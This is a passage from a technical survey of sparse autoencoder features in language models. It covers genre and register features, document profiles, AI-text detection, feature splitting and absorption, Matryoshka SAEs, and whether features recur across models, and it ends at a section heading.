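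The published examples also give little evidence that slow features track genre. The slow features concern cosmology, alpine soil microbes, muscle cars and ethnic conflict. Perhaps the closest to a register is one for stories of personal growth. The obvious traces of document types are among the fast features, which include ones for the phrase "U.S. Pat. No.", the terms of software licences and SQL commands that create tables.

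A genre feature could also be fast because it is active throughout the document. If a feature has the same strength on every token of a contract, its state settles at that strength whatever λ is, and it settles sooner when λ is low. Training has no reason to give such a feature a long half-life, because the model's activations already supply the signal at every token. A high λ therefore marks features that are worth carrying forward between activations, and a search restricted to slow, high-λ features could miss the best context features in the dictionary.

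Temporal SAEs have features with labels such as "medical case reports", "court case citations" and "patent descriptions". Bhalla and colleagues also trained a comparison dictionary without the loss that rewards steadiness, and it has close counterparts for the last two. Researchers evidently don't need that loss to find features of this sort, and nobody seems to have measured whether it makes the features better at marking whole documents.

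### Features that are nearly always active

A feature for a very broad kind of text, such as formal prose, would be active on a large share of all tokens. Such widely active features exist, but researchers suspected that they were a flaw in SAE training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of the dense features from the activations in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the same number of ordinary features didn't have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the model's activations.

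Most of the densest features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two features to represent one axis. This would suit a contrast like formal against informal. But the classes that Sun and colleagues identified are different:

- position in the sentence, paragraph or text
- how uncertain the model is about the next token
- the first letter of the next token
- whether the current token is a content word, such as a noun or verb
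- the direction in which activations vary most
- the idea currently under discussion in a passage

The features in the last class come closest to carrying document-level information, but their meaning changes from text to text. In one passage, a pair of features in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. When the team steered with such pairs, a language model judge could usually match the new text to one feature's examples from the same passage, calling only 2 to 5% of cases unclear. With examples from other passages, it called 53 to 80% unclear. A feature like this might distinguish the contract from the surrounding forum post in one text and do something unrelated in another.

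The list has no class for genre or register, but this is weak evidence against such features. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found. The 10% threshold also excludes features for all but very broad kinds of text. Patent backgrounds and court opinions each make up less than 10% of The Pile, so a feature that fired on every token of one of these genres and nowhere else would not count as dense in that corpus.

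### Groups of features that occur together

A further experiment in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that subject information is spread over groups of features. For each feature, the paper identified eight partners, the features most often active within 16 tokens of it relative to chance. It then followed a passage on one subject with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. The partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. The original feature showed a smaller difference, so the group was a better guide to the subject.

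Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, applied a similar idea to a whole dictionary, a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They divided 50,000 documents from The Pile into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active anywhere in each block. For a pair of features, let *m*₁₁ be the number of blocks in which both are active, *m*₀₀ the number in which neither is, and *m*₁₀ and *m*₀₁ the numbers in which only the first or only the second is. The phi coefficient is

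$$\phi=\frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}.$$

This is the ordinary correlation between two on-off signals. The following counts, for 1,000 invented blocks, show why it is better than simply counting how often two features overlap:

| Pair of features | Both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
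| "et al." and statistical tests | 80 | 20 | 40 | 860 | 0.70 |
| "et al." and full stops | 95 | 5 | 855 | 45 | 0 |

The full-stop feature is active in more blocks with "et al." than the statistics feature is, but only because it is active in 95% of all blocks. It is no more common in blocks with "et al." than elsewhere, so its φ is zero.

Li and colleagues used these coefficients to sort the features into groups. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short texts and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The team used The Pile's source labels to interpret the groups but not to form them. It ran 10,000 documents through the model, noted which group had the largest share of its features active in each block, and counted how many blocks from each source went to each group.

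The dialogue group is the most interesting of the three because it was prominent in both chat logs and parliamentary proceedings. These share little subject matter, but in both, people address one another, so the group seems to reflect register more than topic. This isn't conclusive, since the parliamentary source is multilingual and the group might partly reflect text that is unlike the rest of the corpus. The group for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures of co-occurrence that the team tried, but subject, symbols and source could each explain it, and this evidence doesn't separate them.

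Features in the same group also tend to have similar directions. A classifier could predict a feature's group from its direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. This rules out chance but gives little indication of the effect's size. Three groups are also far too few to separate contracts from court opinions, or recipes from instruction manuals.

### One profile per document

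To compare whole documents, researchers reduce the features' strengths on all the tokens to one number per feature. The resulting list is a profile of the document. How they reduce it matters more than it might seem. Take a feature for judicial prose that has a strength of 2 whenever it is active:

| Text | Tokens | Active tokens | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinion | 1,000 | 600 | 2 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
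| Encyclopedia article quoting an opinion | 1,000 | 30 | 2 | 60 | 0.06 |
| Short court order | 50 | 30 | 2 | 60 | 1.2 |

The maximum is the same for all three texts. The sum depends on length, so it can't distinguish the short order from the encyclopedia article. Only the mean separates the two court documents from the article. But in a long letter, a feature for the opening "Dear" would have a mean near zero, while the maximum would preserve its activation. The mean is therefore the natural choice for register, and the maximum for genre conventions that appear only once.

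*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* profiles a document by taking each feature's maximum activation across the tokens. Each profile has 65,536 entries, one for each feature in a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. That model processes all the texts, whether a person or another model wrote them. To compare two collections, the team calculates, for each feature, the share of documents in each collection that activate it, then lists the features with the largest differences.

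The team tested this on collections whose differences it already knew. One test used a model's answers to the same questions in several tones, and the other used film descriptions sorted by the film's genre. GPT-5 rated each of the top five features as matching the known difference (1), related to it (0.5) or unrelated (0). The average was 0.8 for tone and 0.75 for film genre. The tone result is the relevant one here because the questions were the same and mainly the manner of the answers changed. Film genre is a matter of content, since descriptions of a musical and an action film are the same kind of text. The top feature for the casual tone represented slang and informal speech, while the top feature for an "imaginative" tone represented groups gathering to share stories, which GPT-5 rated as unrelated.

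The method also needed only 3.5 million tokens to find what distinguished three recent chatbots from nine others, while two methods that used a language model to compare the answers directly needed over 25 million each. Once a profile exists, researchers can reuse it in any number of comparisons.

A difference in register between two collections can mislead when it is a side effect of a difference in content. Bhalla and colleagues compared chatbot replies that human raters had chosen with ones they had rejected. A feature labeled "legal and formal language" was noticeably more active in the rejected replies, although the raters probably had no objection to formal language. The prompts were often harmful requests, and many rejected replies complied at length, with quotations and references, while the preferred reply was a short, irrelevant sentence. Rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and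 chosen ones 38.

Profiles can also show which features tend to occur in the same documents. In a sample of The Pile, question-and-answer features tended to occur with software features, and biographical features with category-list features. The first pair came from Stack Exchange-style discussions and the second from Wikipedia articles. Neither feature in a pair would identify the source by itself, because exams also have questions and answers, and newspapers also contain biographies.

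The team also planted ten texts among 990 from The Pile. Some of the ten discussed the rules of baseball in slang. The profiles revealed the link between baseball and slang and the other planted combinations. A language model that read all the texts to look for correlations did not reliably find these combinations, and its answers changed when the team shuffled the texts.

Because each feature in a profile has a description, researchers can keep only the features they care about. The team did this with 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied separately in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. When the team kept only the style features, the paragraphs clustered by style. Two ordinary embedding methods clustered them by topic, even though one of the methods accepts instructions about what to represent. WebOrganizer's clusters had the same bias towards topic, and choosing features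 by their descriptions seems to be a practical way to avoid it.

### Telling machine text from human text

The most thorough tests of document profiles concern whether a person or a language model wrote a text. This distinction is more like data source than genre, since a model can write an essay or a product review. It can be detected only from traces in the text.

*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* sums the activations of each Gemma 2 2B feature over a text and passes the sums to a classifier that detects artificial text. Only 1 to 2% of the roughly 16,000 features accounted for 90% of the classifier's improvement during training. Two features in layer 16, one that responds to needlessly complex writing and one that responds to assertive claims, were useful for detection across many kinds of text. For most kinds, it was enough to know whether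 the feature was active anywhere in the text.

Other features were useful in only one domain:

| Domain | What the feature responds to in machine-written text |
|---|---|
| arXiv papers | Overcomplicated syntax |
| Finance | Excessive detail |
| Reddit | Speculative connections |
| Wikipedia | Invented facts |
| Medicine | An unsuitable tone |

These features separate human from machine text within a domain, such as arXiv papers or Reddit posts, rather than marking the domain itself. This suggests that the signs of machine writing depend on the kind of document. The features' descriptions should be treated with caution, though. Neuronpedia describes the complexity feature as responding to mathematical expressions and the assertive-claims feature as responding to keywords about diabetes. The team considers its broader readings more accurate, but both may be partly right.

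The classifier did better with these sums than with the model's average activations, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Unlike an average, a sum grows with the length of the text, so the dictionary version had information about length that the other lacked. This makes the result weaker evidence against Kantamneni and colleagues' negative findings on dictionaries than it first appears.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built an AI-text detector that an outsider could check. They recorded the maximum activation of each feature over the text in four layers, discarded features whose automatic descriptions predicted their activity poorly, and trained a linear classifier on the rest. The training texts were written by people and 41 language models. The next table gives AUCs on similar held-out texts and on two collections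 less like the training texts.

| Classifier | Familiar texts | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of grammar, punctuation and function words | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 2 2B retrained as a detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Profile with all features | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Profile with well-described features only | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |

The retrained model was nearly perfect on familiar texts, but its performance dropped more than the profiles' did on unfamiliar ones, presumably because it had learned details specific to the training collection. The counts in the first row are a modern version of Biber's method for measuring register, with over 930 entries, and they did much worse than the profiles throughout.

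Discarding the poorly described features made detection worse. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, the full profile caught 82% of the machine texts in the COLING test set and the reduced profile caught 61%, so part of the pattern was in features that nobody could yet describe well. When Dugan and colleagues first trained the dictionaries further on texts from the detection task, both profiles caught 89%.

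Another test used a single genre, academic peer reviews. Both the simple counts and the profiles separated human reviews from GPT-4o's with an AUC of 1.00. Perhaps machine writing is easier to recognise within one genre, where differences between genres don't interfere. But this test also involved far fewer language models than the mixed collection, and that alone could explain much of the improvement.

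### When one feature is enough

One feature can identify a document type if the type has a pattern that recurs throughout the text and is rare elsewhere. Programming languages have such a pattern, and so do patent backgrounds, at least compared with the eight other sources that Gurnee and colleagues used. A single feature is less likely to be enough for a type defined by a combination of traits, such as Stack Exchange, which combines software topics with a question-and-answer form.

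Suppose that 500 of 10,000 documents come from Stack Exchange. A question-and-answer feature is active in 450 of them and in 475 of the others, so its precision for identifying Stack Exchange is 49%. A software feature is also active in 90% of the Stack Exchange documents and in 10% of the others. If the two features are independent within each group, both are active in 405 Stack Exchange documents and about 48 others. Requiring both raises precision to 89% but lowers recall from 90% to 81%. In practice, the features would not be independent, since other programming forums have both, so the combination would be a good sign of a programming forum but would not reliably distinguish Stack Exchange from the rest.

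When a combination of features works, the researcher may be combining them rather than the model, as with a linear probe. The model could use the two features separately, one to predict that an answer will follow a question and the other to predict function names. The grouping by Li and colleagues and the detectors above don't test what later layers do with the features, so they can't show whether the model combines them.

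Like average activations, profiles discard the order of a text, so they can't show where the Swedish food blog turns from a story into a recipe. A running state keeps the order, but it lags slightly behind the text. With a half-life of eight tokens, if a narrative feature turned off at the start of the recipe, its state would fall to a quarter of its value there after 16 tokens.

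## What happens when the dictionary grows

A researcher chooses a dictionary's size before training it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this number is separate from the number of features in the model, which nobody knows. If a small dictionary has a feature for legal text and a larger one trained on the same activations doesn't, the difference must come from the dictionaries, because the model is the same.

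A feature might count as surviving in a larger dictionary if that dictionary has a feature with nearly the same direction, or one that is active on the same tokens. These two tests mostly agree for close matches. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared two dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. Among pairs of features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, that similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similar their activity was. A feature that fails both tests can still survive in a looser sense, if several narrower features together cover the same tokens.

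### Base64 and technical writing

The best-known family of features comes from the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Their 512-feature dictionary has one base64 feature, which seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three, which together cover about the same tokens, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more.

Of the three features, one responds more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third was harder to interpret. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, so the team decoded other strings that activated it. The decoded strings contained readable text, while the strongest examples for the other two features did not.

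The division between letters and digits reflects how the tokenizer works. The tokenizer merges two digits in a row into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The two features raise the scores of largely the same tokens, but the digit feature has much lower logit weights for digits. The model makes this distinction, though it has little to do with base64 as a kind of text.

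The smallest dictionary also has three features for technical writing. In the larger ones, these divide by subject and by article, since slightly different phrases follow "the" and "a". The finer features also favour different continuations:

| Dictionary size | Where the feature is active | Words it favours after "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Mathematical prose | denominator, remainder, theorem |
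| 16,384 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| 16,384 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| 16,384 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

To link features across sizes, the team used masked cosine similarity. For two features with activity **f** and **g** over the same tokens, it is

$$\max\big(\cos(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{g}\mid f>0),\ \cos(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{g}\mid g>0)\big),$$

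where each cosine uses only the tokens on which the named feature is active. Suppose a broad feature is active on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one on 100 of them, always with strength 1. Their ordinary cosine similarity is 100/√(1,000 × 100), or 0.32, which makes them look only loosely related. On the narrow feature's own tokens they are identical, so the masked similarity is 1.

The team drew a link wherever this measure exceeded about 0.4, a threshold that kept the diagram readable while still showing some of the splitting. This threshold is lenient, since the broad feature in the example would need to be active on only 16% of the narrow feature's tokens (√0.16 = 0.4). A link therefore means that two features overlap, but not necessarily that one contains the other. Features at one dictionary size may both split and merge to form those at the next, so the diagram isn't a tree.

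Small dictionaries tend to have pure context features and pure token features. As the dictionary grows, both kinds split into token-in-context features. One small dictionary has a feature for the token "P" at the start of a word, wherever it occurs, while larger ones have separate features for "P" in different contexts. The hundred or more features for "the" arise the same way. A context feature for legal text could also split into features for "the", "shall" and "rent" in legal text.

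### Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama Scope

Splitting also happens in much larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two features in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so a larger dictionary can add subjects as well as split existing ones.

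Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text. The chance of having one passed 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning features that were active at least once in a large sample. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features.

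That rule comes from the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and it may not carry over to genres. If it does, a fairly small dictionary should be enough for common document types. Enron emails make up 0.14% of The Pile, or about one part in 700, so a dictionary with a few thousand live features should be large enough to represent them. The concern would then be what happens to genre features as the dictionary grows further.

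*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, with sizes including about 32,000 and 128,000 features. The team found the features closest in direction to a layer 15 feature for historical events that harmed humanity. All of them concerned wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events. The larger dictionary had a feature active only on Brexit, while the closest feature in the smaller dictionaries covered historical movements in general. The team took this as evidence that wider dictionaries learn entirely new features, but it could also be ordinary splitting if the general feature was already active on Brexit.

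Some narrowing follows from arithmetic. Both dictionaries use about 50 features per token, so the average feature is active on 0.15% of tokens in the smaller one (50/32,768) and 0.04% in the larger. Quadrupling the dictionary's size without changing the number of active features makes the average feature four times rarer, whatever the model represents. A few features can still be broad, but most have to be narrow.

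### When a broad feature stops responding

A broad feature can also remain but fail to activate on some of the tokens it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption* by studying first letters, where the correct answer is always clear. One Gemma Scope feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seems to mark tokens that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead.

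The "short" feature carried the information about the letter. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with a probe for S as the main feature's was, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. After the team removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, where a narrow feature carries a broad feature's information in some cases and the broad feature is inactive in those cases.

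An illustrative example with invented numbers shows why training favours it. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to its activation on every word of legal text, and a further (0, 1) on the word "Lessee". The activation is then (1, 0) on an ordinary legal word and (1, 1) on "Lessee". Two dictionaries can rebuild both exactly:

| | Directions | Active on "Lessee" | Sum of strengths on "Lessee" |
|---|---|---|---|
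| Separate features | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Both, at 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | Only the second, at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without worsening reconstruction. The encoder can easily produce it by computing the legal feature's strength as the first number minus the second, which gives 1 on ordinary legal words and 0 on "Lessee". The legal feature would therefore miss one of the most distinctively legal words in the lease.

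More gaps can open as the dictionary grows. Take the sentence from earlier, "The Lessee shall pay the rent to the Lessor on the first day of each month":

| New narrow features in the dictionary | Words on which the legal feature is active |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 16 |
| "Lessee" and "Lessor" | 14 |
| "the" in legal text | 11 |
| "shall" and "rent" in legal text | 9 |

Someone labelling the feature at the last stage might not recognise that it represents legal text in general. But the model would still add the same legal direction to all sixteen words, and a probe could find it.

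Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it excludes cases in which several narrow features together absorb the broad one, or in which the broad feature is weakened but still active.

In their toy experiments, an SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but missed some occurrences of one feature when another could occur only alongside it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general theory. Dictionary learning tends to keep features separate if switching one off leaves the possible values of the others unchanged. A legal feature and a "Lessee" feature would fail this condition, because switching off the legal feature would rule out "Lessee".

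Absorption may be only one of several ways that an SAE loses a broad feature. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained SAEs 200 times on artificial data with known, nested features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full set of features, and none merged features in the way the theory predicts. Training had apparently not reached the solutions that the theory describes.

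### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to protect broad features by changing the training loss. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is one dictionary that contains several smaller ones. In the main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to rebuild the activation without help from the rest. So did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720, and finally all 65,536. Leaving out a small term that deals with unused features, the loss is

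$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\lVert \mathbf{x}-\Big(\mathbf{b}+\sum_{j\le m} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j\Big)\Big\rVert_2^2,$$

where 𝓜 is the list of sizes, **d**ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and *f*ⱼ its strength.

In the lease example, suppose the legal feature is among the first 2,048 and the "Lessee" feature comes later. In the smallest dictionary, the squared error on "Lessee" is 1 if the legal feature is active and 2 if it isn't. Absorption now increases the error, because the smallest dictionary has no "Lessee" feature to make up for the inactive legal feature. The "Lessee" feature can still appear in a larger dictionary, where it only has to add what is specific to the word.

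The team trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B using text from The Pile, and compared them with ordinary SAEs of the same size. The next table gives results at an average of 40 active features per token.

| | Ordinary BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The loss of accuracy is small, though training took about 50% longer. Most of this evidence is about spelling, but the team also found an example closer to meaning in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the matching feature was inactive on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features kept the broad feature intact and also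 had the narrow ones.

Findings about gender in children's stories may not carry over to legal register. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs on models trained to play board games, where the true features are known. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear at a different level of sparsity.

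### No single right size

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. They argue that SAEs don't find such a set at any dictionary size. If they are right, researchers can't read off a model's genres by looking for the correct size.

Their test of completeness, called stitching, adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the feature holds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice, so the team could replace the related features in the smaller dictionary with the new one. Testing every combination would take too long, so the team mostly sorted features by whether their direction resembled any in the smaller dictionary.

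Stitching has been applied to dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, starting with one of 768 features and one of 1,536. In the larger dictionary, 657 features had no close match in the smaller one. One of these is active on "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's reconstruction was considerably worse on text containing that phrase. Stitching could also show whether the Brexit feature in Llama Scope was really new.

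To see whether features divide further, the team trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 directions and rebuilt each original one from about four of them, explaining 55% of the variance. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, fame, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

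The parts also resembled features in ordinary dictionaries about the same size as the meta-SAE, so a large dictionary's features are often combinations of a small one's. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for any coloured shape. If it has room for nine features, it can instead use one for each combination, such as blue squares. A sparsity penalty favours this because only one feature is active at a time.

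Kinds of text and common words could combine in the same way. With 20 kinds of text and 100 words, a dictionary could use 120 features, with two active on each token, or 2,000 token-in-context features, with one active on each token. A large dictionary would therefore probably contain many features like "the" in legal text, even if the model itself represents "the" and legal text separately.

Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small models, and their cutoff for a close match was 0.7 in one and 0.4 in the other. A different cutoff could easily change the exact counts. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task.

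### Properties that vary by degree

The features in the examples so far have been either on or off, but a text can also be more or less formal. If a model represents a property as a curve or surface instead of a single direction, an SAE can keep dividing it into smaller pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) showed this with points on a circle. As the dictionary grew, each feature covered a shorter arc, and the loss continued to fall slightly.

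Splitting one common property into many features can crowd out rarer ones. If every property in the data is either on or off, a new feature is most useful when it covers the most frequent property still missing. But if one very common property varies along a curve, and dividing that curve more finely always helps, most new features may go toward dividing it. In a simulation of this case, a dictionary of 100 million features captured only 3 million distinct ones.

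Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this, and some of their results suggest otherwise. When they varied the strength of the property as well as its position on the curve, which they consider more realistic, SAEs stopped at about two features per dimension. If formality is a single axis, an SAE would then have one feature for formal text and one for informal text, like the opposed pairs among the dense features described earlier.

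*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how five SAE designs, including Matryoshka, represent years, colours, temperatures and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature covered part of a property's range and overlapped with others, and the SAEs used many more features than the number of dimensions the property required. Among the features for years, some followed the last digit and others the decade, and the order of the years appeared only when the whole group was considered together.

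Groups like this are hard to find by comparing feature directions. For colours, days and temperature, similarity in direction did not show which features belonged together, while measures based on which features were active together did much better. Stitching and the Llama Scope comparison both match features by direction. If registers behave like colours, these comparisons could miss some of the features that replace a broad register feature.

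### Real divisions or products of the method

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a model has an ideal set of fine features, which an unlimited dictionary would find and a small dictionary summarises. On this view, a "legal text" feature in a small dictionary stands for many finer features, perhaps for definitions, citations and obligations, each with its own effect on the model's prediction of the next word. If so, the number of legal features should level off once the dictionary is large enough.

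Alternatively, the dictionary's size and sparsity may determine how finely the features divide. The model could then have a single direction for legal text, which a large dictionary obscures by splitting it into dozens of narrow features. A probe for legal text would work equally well whatever the dictionary's size. The features would divide along whatever lines reduce the sparsity penalty, such as frequent words, and a different training loss would change the divisions.

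The differences in logit weights are weaker evidence for real fine features than they seem, even though SAE training doesn't use the model's predictions. In a one-layer model, a feature's logit weights follow directly from its direction. If a direction is the sum of one for "the" and one for machine learning, its logit weights are the sum of theirs, and it will favour "dataset" and "classifier" even if the model represents the two separately. The feature for readable base64 is more convincing because nobody was looking for that distinction, but it doesn't show how many features the distinction requires.

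Whether the number of features levels off is not a reliable test either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. In its toy networks, which had a known set of tasks to solve, the number of features levelled off when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but with a weak penalty it was still growing at the largest dictionary size tested.

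The Matryoshka comparison is the best evidence that the method matters. The model, layer, dictionary size and average sparsity were the same, yet changing the loss reduced the number of features per letter from three to one. The distinctions between fine features may well be real, but the number of features depends at least partly on the method. The lack of a general feature for legal text in a large dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model has no such category. A smaller dictionary, the early part of a Matryoshka one, or a probe might still find it.

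Most of these studies track individual features, concepts or first letters across dictionary sizes, rather than labels for genre, register or source. Bussmann and colleagues come closest to tracking such labels. They tested dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on 35 yes-or-no tasks, some of them about language, code and news, using the best single feature for each task. As size increased, Matryoshka dictionaries improved or held steady on almost all their measures, while other designs often got worse. The overall probing score also covers tasks about professions and sentiment, so it doesn't measure the effect on document types separately.

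The Pile's source labels would allow a more direct test. At each dictionary size, a researcher could record the F1 of the best single feature for a source such as FreeLaw, then add features until the score stopped rising. Chanin and colleagues count a feature as split if adding another raises F1 by more than 0.03. The test would have to score individual tokens. Bussmann and colleagues averaged features over each text, and with averaging, a legal feature that is active on only 9 of the 16 words in the lease could still identify the document.

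## Whether different models and training runs share these features

A researcher who finds a feature for court opinions in one dictionary might reasonably ask whether anybody else would find it. That depends on what changes in between. Studies make four different comparisons, which are easy to run together:

- a second dictionary for the same model, trained from different random starting values (a new seed)
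- a second copy of the model, trained on the same data from a new seed
- a different model, perhaps with another size, design or tokenizer
- a base model and its chat version

Each model usually has its own dictionary, so if the court-opinion feature is missing, the model may lack it or the dictionary may have failed to find it. Comparisons between models therefore mean little without knowing how much two dictionaries for the same model differ.

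### When a feature is active and what it does

Each model has its own coordinates, so researchers can't compare directions across models. They can run both models on the same text and compare when features are active. The activation correlation of feature *i* in one model and feature *j* in another is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t \big(f_i(t)-\bar f_i\big)\big(g_j(t)-\bar g_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_i(t)-\bar f_i\big)^2\,\sum_t \big(g_j(t)-\bar g_j\big)^2}},$$

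where *f* and *g* are the features' strengths on token *t* and the bars mark averages. A feature's match is the feature in the other model with the highest correlation. The logit-weight correlation uses the same formula, but the sum runs over the tokens in the vocabulary, and the features' logit weights replace their strengths. It compares what the features do to the next token's score.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models on the same data with different seeds, then trained a dictionary of 4,096 features for each model. They looked for matching features between the two dictionaries over about 41 million tokens.

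| Feature | Activation correlation with its match |
|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.91 |
| Base64 | 0.85 |
| Median feature | 0.72 |
| Median neuron | 0.46 |

All four named features mark a kind of text and recur better than the median feature. But they are the easy cases described earlier, so a feature for contracts, for example, might not recur as well.

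The two Arabic features have a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23, even though both strongly raise the scores of Arabic tokens. The correlation counts every token equally, and Arabic tokens are a tiny part of the vocabulary. The ideal weight for every other token is probably zero, but features in superposition inevitably affect unrelated tokens, and this interference differs between the models. Suppose that 100 of 50,000 tokens are Arabic and that both features give each of them a weight of 4. If the remaining weights are random around zero and independent between the two features, with a standard deviation of ⅓, the correlation is only about 0.22, despite the identical weights on Arabic tokens.

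The measures can diverge even further. Citations of articles in *PLOS ONE* contain identifiers such as "pone.0082392". Each model has a feature that is active on "pone" and predicts the full stop after it. These two features have an activation correlation of 0.98, but their logit-weight correlation is negative. The full stop is the only token with a high weight in both models, so the rest of the comparison is noise.

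A better measure of effect multiplies a feature's strength on each token by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. This leaves out the thousands of tokens that were never likely. Bricken and colleagues found that correlations between these products mostly agreed with activation correlations, so they treat activation correlation as a good stand-in for similarity in both activation and effect. They make this claim only for one-layer models, where no later layer can change a feature's effect.

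### Three of the comparisons on one scale

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for matches to Pythia-160M's features in three other sets of features. The average activation correlation was 0.81 in a second set of dictionaries for the same model, 0.76 in a Pythia model trained from another seed, and 0.74 in Mamba, a model of similar size that uses a running state instead of attention.

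Most of the disagreement is therefore present when only the dictionary changes. Training a new model lowers the average by another 0.05, and switching to a different design lowers it by 0.02 more. The figure for Mamba may be slightly too high, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so twice as many candidates for each match. Both models also use the same tokenizer and were trained on The Pile. Still, over 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, while individual neurons in the two models showed almost no correspondence.

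The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word, a suffix or a punctuation mark. Features for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Context features for genre or register probably belong in the middle group. Two features with a moderate correlation may still respond to the same things. Suppose that two features for legal text are active on only the same three tokens of a long text, one with strengths of 3, 1 and 1 and the other with strengths of 1, 1 and 3. Their correlation is about 7/11, or 0.64.

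Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, used Jaccard similarity and found no systematic divergence between Mamba and the smaller Pythia-70M over 10 million tokens. Jaccard similarity ignores activation strength, so it treats two features as identical if they activate on the same tokens, even when one activates more strongly.

### Two dictionaries for one model

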